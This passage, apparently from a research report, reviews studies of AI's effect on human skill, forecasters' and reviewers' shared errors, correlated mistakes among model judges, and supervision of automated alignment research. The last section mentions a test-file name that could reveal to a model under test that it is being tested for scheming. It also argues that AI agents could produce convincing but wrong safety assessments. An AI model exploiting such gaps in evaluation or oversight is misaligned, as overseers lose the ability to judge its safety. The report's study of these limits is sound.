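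There is some direct evidence that AI-assisted code is maintainable. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which programmers took over code that others had written with or without AI. According to He and colleagues, the code written with AI was no harder for them to develop further. The experiment is a good test of whether the next programmer can work with the code, but not of whether everyone has misunderstood what it was meant to do.

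### Learning an unfamiliar library

Reviewers also need to know how to work out why code fails. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people who are still learning to do this. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct solutions.

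Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It covered the ideas behind Trio, reading code that uses it, and finding errors in that code. According to Anthropic's summary, people who had used AI averaged 50% and those who had not averaged 67%. The summary's chart shows about 65% for the second group, which fits better with the paper's gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on the tasks (about 23 minutes versus 25), although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second one.

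The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is tentative. The people without AI may have done better on these questions because they ran into more errors and had to fix them, which gave them practice at debugging.

The researchers watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups. Twelve people leaned on it heavily:

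- Four had it write everything. They were the fastest and scored 39%.
- Another four began with questions but handed over all the coding by the second task. They scored 35%.
- The remaining four repeatedly asked it to find or fix their errors. They were the slowest and scored 24%.

The other 12 averaged about 70%, roughly the same as people without AI. Seven asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. Three requested explanations along with the code, and two had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. People chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have ended up in these groups. Still, the last two people show that programmers can learn from code they let a model write.

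Like the pupils with GPT Base, these programmers failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had. They also didn't pick up the model's mistakes, because the assistant could solve both tasks correctly. The danger comes later, when someone who never learned to debug Trio has to review a model's code that uses it. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. A programmer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to learn how it works.

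### Do programmers' mistakes become more alike?

If thousands of programmers use the same model, they might all make the same mistakes, just as writers who used the same model produced more similar stories. Studies of model-written code give some reason to expect this. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three models was simpler and more repetitive than code from people. The models' code had fewer maintenance problems but more high-risk security flaws.

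Different models also have different weaknesses. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used automatic tools to look for defects and found that Python code from one model often reused names in confusing ways, while another model tended to define classes that did too little. A company might therefore see one kind of defect everywhere if its programmers all use one model, and a wider mix if they use several.

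But both studies examined what models write by themselves, so there is little direct evidence on whether people who work with a model produce defects that are more alike than those of people who work without one. Programmers may correct the model's recurring mistakes, or their instructions may differ so much that the similarity disappears.

Programmers also made the same mistakes as each other before they had AI. In Perry and colleagues' signing task, the most common flaw among people with Codex was a weak source of random numbers, which came from the library Codex tended to choose. But this was the only security flaw in the code of about 61% of people with Codex and 64% of those without it. Models learn from public code, so they may repeat mistakes that were already widespread.

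Overlap matters most when another model reviews the code, as now happens for most pull requests at He and colleagues' company. The reviewing model might read "an extra 10% off sale prices" the same way as the model that wrote the code. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because language models tend to make the same errors, as Kohli's panel showed.

### Checks that do not depend on the reviewer

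A test either passes or fails, whatever the reviewer believes about the code. But it can catch a misreading only if its expected answers come from somewhere other than the model that wrote the code. The shop's programmer could ask a colleague to write tests from the original sentence before either of them sees the model's work. If the model and the colleague each misread one rule in 50, independently of each other, both would misread the same rule once in 2,500. In practice, shared misreadings would be more common than that, because an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead them both.

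Tests also cover only the examples that someone thought to try. In formal verification, programmers state a property in mathematical terms, and a person or a model writes a proof that the code has that property for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step of the proof and rejects it if there is a gap, even if the argument would have persuaded a reviewer.

Writing formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. No reviewer could read that much, but nobody has to, because a proof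 checker can check the proofs automatically.

The project started from "fuzz tests", which feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that programs built from 239 of these tests would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system, so people still have to trust that the model matches real machines.

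They also have to trust that the property is the right one. A shop's website can run without ever crashing and still charge £70 for the coat. Claude could give a valid proof that the code takes exactly 30% off for members at every price, and the shop would still lose money. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have no obvious reason to understate what proofs can do.

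Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding agent, had a Claude model translate existing code into formal languages and look for problems. This led to 16 pull requests with fixes. They consider the method excellent for finding bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. A model that derives its specification from the shop's code could easily conclude that members are supposed to get 30% off, and the specification would then contain the same misreading.

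Some requirements are also hard to state formally. Wayne (2026), who teaches TLA+, a language for specifying software designs, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that TLA+ can't express every property people care about, and that a correct design can still lead to faulty code. The Anthropic project avoided the second problem by proving its results about the compiled code that computers run.

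Proofs are therefore most useful as an independent check on properties that nearly every program should have, such as not crashing. People can state these properties without knowing what a program is for, which leaves less room for misreading. The discount rule is different because only the shop knows what it meant. The programmer could find out by asking the owner what a member should pay for the coat.

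## Do forecasters who consult models share their mistakes?

Language models that forecast world events tend to get the same questions wrong. There is much less evidence that people who consult them pick up those errors. In one large experiment, a deliberately bad assistant made people more accurate individually but may have made them less accurate as a group. The main study of a real forecasting community found no clear shift towards the models, though it could easily have missed a small one.

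### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting suits this question because researchers can eventually check each forecast against what happened. With the chest X-rays, they needed a panel of specialists to decide who was correct. Forecasters also give numbers, so researchers can measure how far each person and model was from the outcome, and in which direction.

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a rail strike a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the strike happens and (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

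Researchers test whether two forecasters share errors by correlating their values of p − o, the error before squaring, across many questions. But part of that error is luck. If two people both give a strike a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, even though both may have reasoned well.

### How a crowd can get worse as its members improve

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research on social influence in which just seeing one another's forecasts made people's opinions less varied and could make their combined forecast less accurate. A model that many people consult could have the same effect, even if they never see one another's forecasts.

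Suppose four people forecast how many ferries will be cancelled by storms next month, and the actual number turns out to be 100. An AI assistant gives each of them a forecast of 140, and each moves their own forecast halfway towards it.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 60 | 100 |
| Person B | 80 | 110 |
| Person C | 110 | 125 |
| Person D | 150 | 145 |
| Average size of a person's error | 30 | 20 |
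| Average forecast | 100 | 120 |
| Error of the average forecast | 0 | 20 |

The assistant's advice was poor, but it still reduced the average person's error by a third. The crowd's average forecast, however, became less accurate. Two people had originally been too low and two too high, so their errors cancelled. With the assistant, nobody was too low, so nothing offset the forecasts that were too high.

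Krogh and Vedelsby showed in the 1990s that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Here, the average individual squared error fell from 1,150 to 687.5, but the spread fell further, from 1,150 to 287.5, so the crowd's squared error rose from 0 to 400. If the assistant's estimate had been 100, the spread would have shrunk by the same amount, but the average would have stayed at 100, the right answer.

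### A bad assistant that helped people

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how advice affects both individuals and crowds. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six numbers for December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots:

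- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like people who have outstanding forecasting records.
- The "noisy" assistant was the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before).
- The control group's chatbot was an older, weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts.

Everyone had to send the chatbot at least one message. The table shows how far forecasts were from the outcomes, in standard deviations of the control group's errors on each question. The group rows use medians.

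| | Control | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without the bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group, without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, individual errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the noisy one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. Yet when the researchers asked the noisy assistant for its own forecasts, those forecasts were too high on every question, by 13% to 471%.

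Bad advice can help people who don't know the right order of magnitude. Few people know how many commercial flights operate on a given day, so the noisy assistant's forecast, though 46% too high, may still have been much better than a guess.

One question, which asked for bitcoin's hash rate, strongly affected the results. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency, with bitcoin's price. The median answer in the noisy group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant did better than the noisy one.

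The group results resemble the ferry example. People with the noisy assistant were still individually more accurate than the control group, but their error as a group was nearly twice as large. This would be expected if the assistant had pushed many of them in the same wrong direction. The group with the superforecasting assistant showed no such increase in group error.

This is only a hint, because Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to drop the question. Their description of the method could also mean that the group rows show the median of people's individual errors, not the error of the median forecast. In that case, the rows would provide little evidence about whether errors cancelled. The researchers conclude that the data leave the effect on crowds unclear.

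The researchers also tested diversity only indirectly, through the group's accuracy. On all six questions, the sizes of people's errors varied less with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant than in the control group. This is another sign that forecasts became more alike, but errors also vary less when they are smaller, so it doesn't show that people made more of the same errors.

The main limitation is that the experiment had only six questions. With nearly a thousand participants, it can show quite precisely how each group did on those questions, but not how the groups would do on others. One question was enough to reverse the ranking of the groups. Researchers need many more questions to estimate the correlation between people's errors and a model's. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would have done without AI.

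### Do different models make the same errors?

If models made independent errors, forecasters who used different models would still make different errors. Spiro tested whether models' errors are independent using three older models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The questions were all settled between 2019 and 2025.

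The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, with 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. On average, all three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

A high correlation between two forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions doesn't prove that they share a bias. Suppose two people toss coins to decide whether to answer 40% or 60%, and half of the events happen. They have no information and don't influence each other, yet the correlation between their errors is 0.96, because both gave too low a probability to every event that happened and too high a probability to every event that didn't. Spiro therefore goes too far in describing the models as "a single oracle with noise".

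Spiro compares 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, which he takes from research published in 2014. If that research measured errors on a different kind of question, the comparison could be badly misleading. Having the same measure for people answering the same questions would help.

Spiro's figures also imply that the models' forecasts differed quite a lot. Subtracting one model's error from another's removes the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. The root-mean-square difference is 25 to 30 percentage points for each pair. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, an average of the three models' forecasts would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, slightly better than the best single model's 0.161.

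Some of the shared errors were avoidable. The Metaculus community's squared error on the same questions was 0.084, about half the best model's, although people could update their forecasts as news arrived.

Newer models still share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more highly correlated errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more from the rest.

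Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, then tried every way of dividing five forecasts per question among the five models, with at most three from any one. The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Its score was on a scale where 0 is the result of always saying 50% and 100 is perfect foresight. They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it:

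| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok was the third most accurate model by itself but the hardest to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini were similar enough that either could largely replace the other. These differences are small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

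Douven found a similar pattern with 15 models. He trained a simple statistical rule to combine their forecasts. The weight the rule gave a model correlated at 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were, but hardly at all with the model's accuracy.

### A forecasting community before and after ChatGPT

Spiro also looked for signs that people had moved towards the models. He used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, he took the community's last forecast before 1 November and its first forecast after 1 February 2023.

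The community tended to move in the direction of the models' forecasts (r = 0.20). But people and models can both move towards the truth as evidence arrives, without either influencing the other. To allow for this, Spiro fitted the equation

change = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The coefficient b measures movement towards what eventually happened, and c measures any further movement towards the models' forecasts. The estimate of c was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). If the community forecast were 30% and the models' forecast 70%, a coefficient of 0.023 would raise the community forecast by about one percentage point.

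The 95% confidence interval for c runs from −0.027 to 0.073, which is evidence against a large effect on the community as a whole, but there could still be a large effect on some of its members. If a fifth of forecasters consulted a model and each moved a third of the way towards its answer, the average forecast would move about 7% of the way, which is within the interval.

If the true coefficient were 0.023, as the study estimated, a study like this one would have only a 23% chance of finding a significant effect. Spiro suggests that around 500 questions would be enough to detect the effect, but his figures imply that a study would need about 1,300 to have an 80% chance of doing so.

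The Metaculus community was also unusually hard to influence. Its forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so its members had little reason to defer to the models. Metaculus combines forecasts using a median that gives more weight to recent ones, which may hardly move if only a few people copy a model.

A further weakness is that none of the three models existed in February 2023. Forecasters then could have used the first version of ChatGPT, whose forecasts may have been quite different. Spiro collected the models' forecasts in 2025, when their training data could have included the outcomes. On more than a quarter of the 568 questions, all three models gave the correct answer so confidently that he flagged it as probably leaked.

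A model's forecasts of past events can be a poor guide to what it would have forecast at the time. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan, 2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of past US inflation compared well with those from standard methods, but most of the forecasts it gave in real time were inaccurate and out of date.

Spiro's data don't show whether forecasters now agree more with one another. He found no change in the variance of community forecasts (p = 0.94), but that variance measures how much the combined forecast differs from one question to the next, so it could stay the same even if individuals agreed more on every question.

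### Did the models inherit human biases?

In a third analysis, Spiro compared the average errors of people and models in five subject areas. A positive error means an overestimate of the chance of "yes".

| Subject | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT | Questions before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 20 / 11 |
| Geopolitics | +0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 90 / 19 |
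| Health | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.17 | 34 / 6 |
| Society | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.03 | 31 / 15 |
| Technology | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.08 | 16 / 8 |

The correlation between people's biases and the models' fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT to −0.28 afterwards, when it should have risen if people had picked up the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, and that the greater danger is that AI will confirm old errors rather than introduce new ones.

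That is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Each correlation is based on five points, and chance could easily produce the change between them. Without technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period, the correlation of 0.87 falls to about 0.55. The later period had just six health questions, so a different outcome on one would have changed their average error by 17 percentage points.

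The method may also explain part of the resemblance before ChatGPT. Spiro used one set of model biases for both periods, and most of the questions came from the earlier period. If unusually few technological predictions happened to come true in those years, people and models would both seem to have overestimated their chances, whether or not one had learned from the other.

### Now that models are as accurate as experts

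Forecasters have much more reason to defer to AI now than they did in early 2023. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from top human forecasters in accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also lists the age of the 2024 forecasts as a weakness.

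Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Most of the leading systems are built for forecasting, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

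Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points per question. The extra bots were weaker, which probably explains much of this, but shared errors would also limit what a larger team could gain.

When people and AI agree, they may not have reached their forecasts independently, because AI systems often learn from human forecasts. On some ForecastBench questions, the systems receive the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably beat it. A system that stays close to the price will repeat many of the market's errors.

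Suppose a market gives an election upset a 40% chance, and a model with access to that price gives it 42%. A forecaster who reads both may count the market's evidence twice. If she then trades on the model's estimate, she helps keep the price where it is, and that price becomes an input to the next model that uses the market. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots in its tournaments to prevent this kind of copying.

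### Are people's forecasts becoming more alike?

Little is known about how often forecasters consult AI, or whether they form their own view first. Finance offers some indirect evidence, because analysts publish forecasts and investors' trades reflect their expectations.

*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate when Italy banned ChatGPT, which suggests that it had been helping them. But *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that an AI tool built into a financial data service could make forecasts less accurate when analysts already had too much to do. Neither result shows whether analysts were wrong about the same companies.

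Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (2026) examines how small investors' trading changed during ChatGPT outages. Investors don't choose when outages happen, so this comparison is more convincing than one between people who use AI and people who don't. During outages, the number of trades fell by about 6%, which suggests that some investors had been using ChatGPT to decide what to buy and sell. Signs of disagreement about individual stocks increased, and trading across different stocks became less coordinated.

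This is the most direct evidence from outside an experiment that access to a chatbot makes people's expectations more alike. However, the study infers investors' opinions from their trades, and it doesn't show that they share mistakes, because investors who agree may all be right.

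## Can people who work with AI still check it?

People who check an AI's work catch some of its mistakes, but in experiments they have missed most of the ones that take specialist knowledge to spot. It is less certain that they get worse at checking the longer they work with a model. Parts of the argument for this have good support, but no study seems to have followed the same people for months and compared how many of a model's errors they caught at the start and at the end.

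### From lost independence to failed oversight

Suppose a council uses a model to decide who gets a disabled parking permit, and an officer checks each decision before it goes out. The model wrongly turns down a woman whose illness lets her walk normally on some days and hardly at all on others. To catch the error, the officer has to look closely at the case. The officer also needs information that the model's summary leaves out, such as the doctor's letter, and enough skill to see that a fluctuating illness can count under the rules.

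A person checking a model's work needs attention, information and skill to catch an error, so modest losses in each add up. Suppose she looks closely at 90% of the model's errors, has the information she needs for 90% of those, and recognises 90% of the errors that meet both conditions. She catches about 73 of every 100 errors. If each figure falls to 80%, she catches about 51, and the number she misses rises from about 27 to 49.

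It is plausible that working with AI lowers all three, but the evidence is uneven:

- **Skill.** People who let a chatbot do the work while they are learning do worse without it. For experienced professionals the evidence is mixed, since only one of the three colonoscopy studies found a fall in unaided detection.
- **Attention.** People gave up sooner on problems just after an AI had helped them, but nobody knows whether this effect grows over months.
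- **Information.** Programmers have the impression that they read less documentation and talk to colleagues less when they work with AI.

The NHS mammogram study is direct evidence that people catch fewer of an AI's errors while they can see its output. But the effect appeared the first time the readers used the software in the experiment, so it doesn't show what long use does. The claim that small losses build up over years until oversight fails is an inference.

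Using a model for a long time could also make people better at checking it. After a year, the officer may have learned that the model mishandles fluctuating illnesses, and she may now read all of those files herself. But she can only learn this if she finds out when the model was wrong, and many overseers rarely do.

If the model improves in the meantime, a decline in checking might not show up in the council's results. The council would find out how much protection against the model's errors it had lost only when an update made the model worse.

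### Checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) put people in roughly the officer's position. They told 106 British freelancers that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and asked them to work out which to believe. Over several weeks, each person considered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

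For each question, people first said how likely they thought each answer was. They then saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, gave new probabilities, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. People got 74% right without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

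After doing their own research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they could tell the two apart to some degree. Many had searched for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing and taken this as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

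Failing to find a flaw in an answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right if the searcher would probably have missed a flaw anyway. Suppose a non-expert can find the flaw in only 20% of wrong answers and never mistakenly finds one in a right answer. If she starts out 75% sure that GPT-4 is right and finds no flaw in twenty minutes of research, she should then be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), or 79%, sure, which is only slightly more than before.

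The list of points may have failed because it came from the model that had made the mistake. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to look at the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, and the specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Specialists might also have checked the answers much better than the freelancers did. Nobody researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer first, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the problem came from seeing it.

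In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) give more detail on an earlier experiment in which 192 people each discussed four such questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model got exactly one of each person's four wrong when asked directly. People ended up with the right answer to that question in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of the 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies, so by that count they saw through its mistakes in about a fifth of the 192 cases.

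Half of these people first read arguments for both answers, written by GPT-3.5. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, and generally less swayed by it. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the model's answer had risen by a factor of about 2.9 on average, compared with 5 for the others. But their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone, and they did not improve on their first answers significantly more than the others did.

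A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that on factual questions, people did best when they talked to the model least. They suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

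That policy works well only while people know things the model doesn't. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model gets 30 of the 100 wrong, including 12 that she knows. If she overrides it on those 12 and accepts its other answers, she scores 82, compared with the model's 70. Now suppose a better model gets only 10 wrong, all on questions she can't answer. Her score rises to 90, but she no longer catches any of its errors.

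### When missed errors become training data

Many companies have a model label data, pay people to correct the labels, and use the result to train other models. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how well people do this kind of checking. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors like those that language models make.

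How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules for what counts were on the screen throughout, but people had to understand them to see the problem. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but only someone who knew about two methods of counting emissions from electricity could tell. Just 21% of people judged it correctly.

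Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no lower and may have been slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so early errors did not make people more careful.

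People who had said in a survey at least a week earlier that they liked AI and automation missed more errors than sceptics did. The sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways too. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the missed errors people would have made alone.

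Checking can remove many errors from data but still leave the worst ones. Suppose a model gets 100 figures wrong, of which 60 are slips and 40 break the rules. If people catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the rule errors, about 11 slips and 28 rule errors remain. There are far fewer errors, but the share that break the rules rises from 40% to 72%.

A model trained on that data could learn to break the same rule. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but a model can learn 28 errors of the same kind as a pattern. If the company also builds its tests from the checked data, the new model will score well for repeating the mistake. Extra annotators may not help, because people who see the same suggestion can agree on the same wrong answer. Beck and colleagues describe this danger but did not train a model to test it, so its size is unknown. Something similar happened in Glickman and Sharot's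 experiment with faces, where a network trained on people's slightly biased answers exaggerated the bias.

### Would a second model catch the errors?

If people miss a model's errors, another model could check for them. Companies already do this with code, as described in the section on programmers. It works best if the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. In essence, it is

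similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-choice questions right. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. (The full measure also takes into account how much probability the models give each option.)

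Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether other models' written answers to exam questions were correct, without showing them the right answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). This is probably because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one.

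In a study of 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. These models are now old, and the study used multiple-choice questions to measure similarity. It found correlations but did not show what caused them.

Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. These figures imply that when one of the three is wrong, another has only about a 40% chance of being right, compared with 92% for an equally accurate independent judge. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would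 make accurate judges all appear wrong on the same pairs.

Weaker models were more independent. The errors of the leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Adding those five to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. The small models were wrong too often for their independence to help much in a simple vote.

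Using a different kind of AI doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised marking system. Spiro also found that forecasting models' errors were strongly correlated. A second model is still likely to catch some mistakes at little cost, but companies that count it as an independent check will overestimate how safe they are.

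### Supervising AI research

Checking is especially hard in AI development, where models now do a growing share of the research and people supervise. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan to have AI agents do the research meant to show whether the next model is safe. They argue that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

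Bowkis and colleagues start with tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a model's good behaviour in experiments shows that it will behave well in use. People make mistakes on such tasks too, but the researchers give several reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to spot. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be those people don't notice. An AI's arguments may also eventually become too difficult for people to follow.

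Models may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer who would never do this herself may miss it because she wouldn't think to look for it. Judges whose errors are independent when they answer a question separately can therefore still miss each other's mistakes when they review each other's work.

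Shared assumptions make it hard to combine results. Suppose five experiments each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all five share a false assumption that hides the tendency, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1 in 20. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they may produce more experiments than anyone can check for those assumptions.

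This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it doesn't apply to all research. For example, Anthropic has built agents that each try to fix one known fault in a model. Benchmarks are used to test whether a fix works, so a reviewer's mistaken opinion can't make a failed fix pass. But people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing, which is one of the tasks Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

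*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives evidence on how good experts are at such judgments. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their ratings in pairs and then revised them. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals on the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

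| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers would have agreed 50% of the time by guessing, and they did barely better than that unless they were very sure. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. It may have helped when researchers were confident, but that group was so small that the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

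Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models from the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement on these pairs was about 77%. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. If the researchers are right, models therefore can't simply take over this part of the supervision.

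But agreement among the ten doesn't show that they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. They would probably have agreed more often if they had all asked the same model for its opinion first, even if that opinion was bad.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

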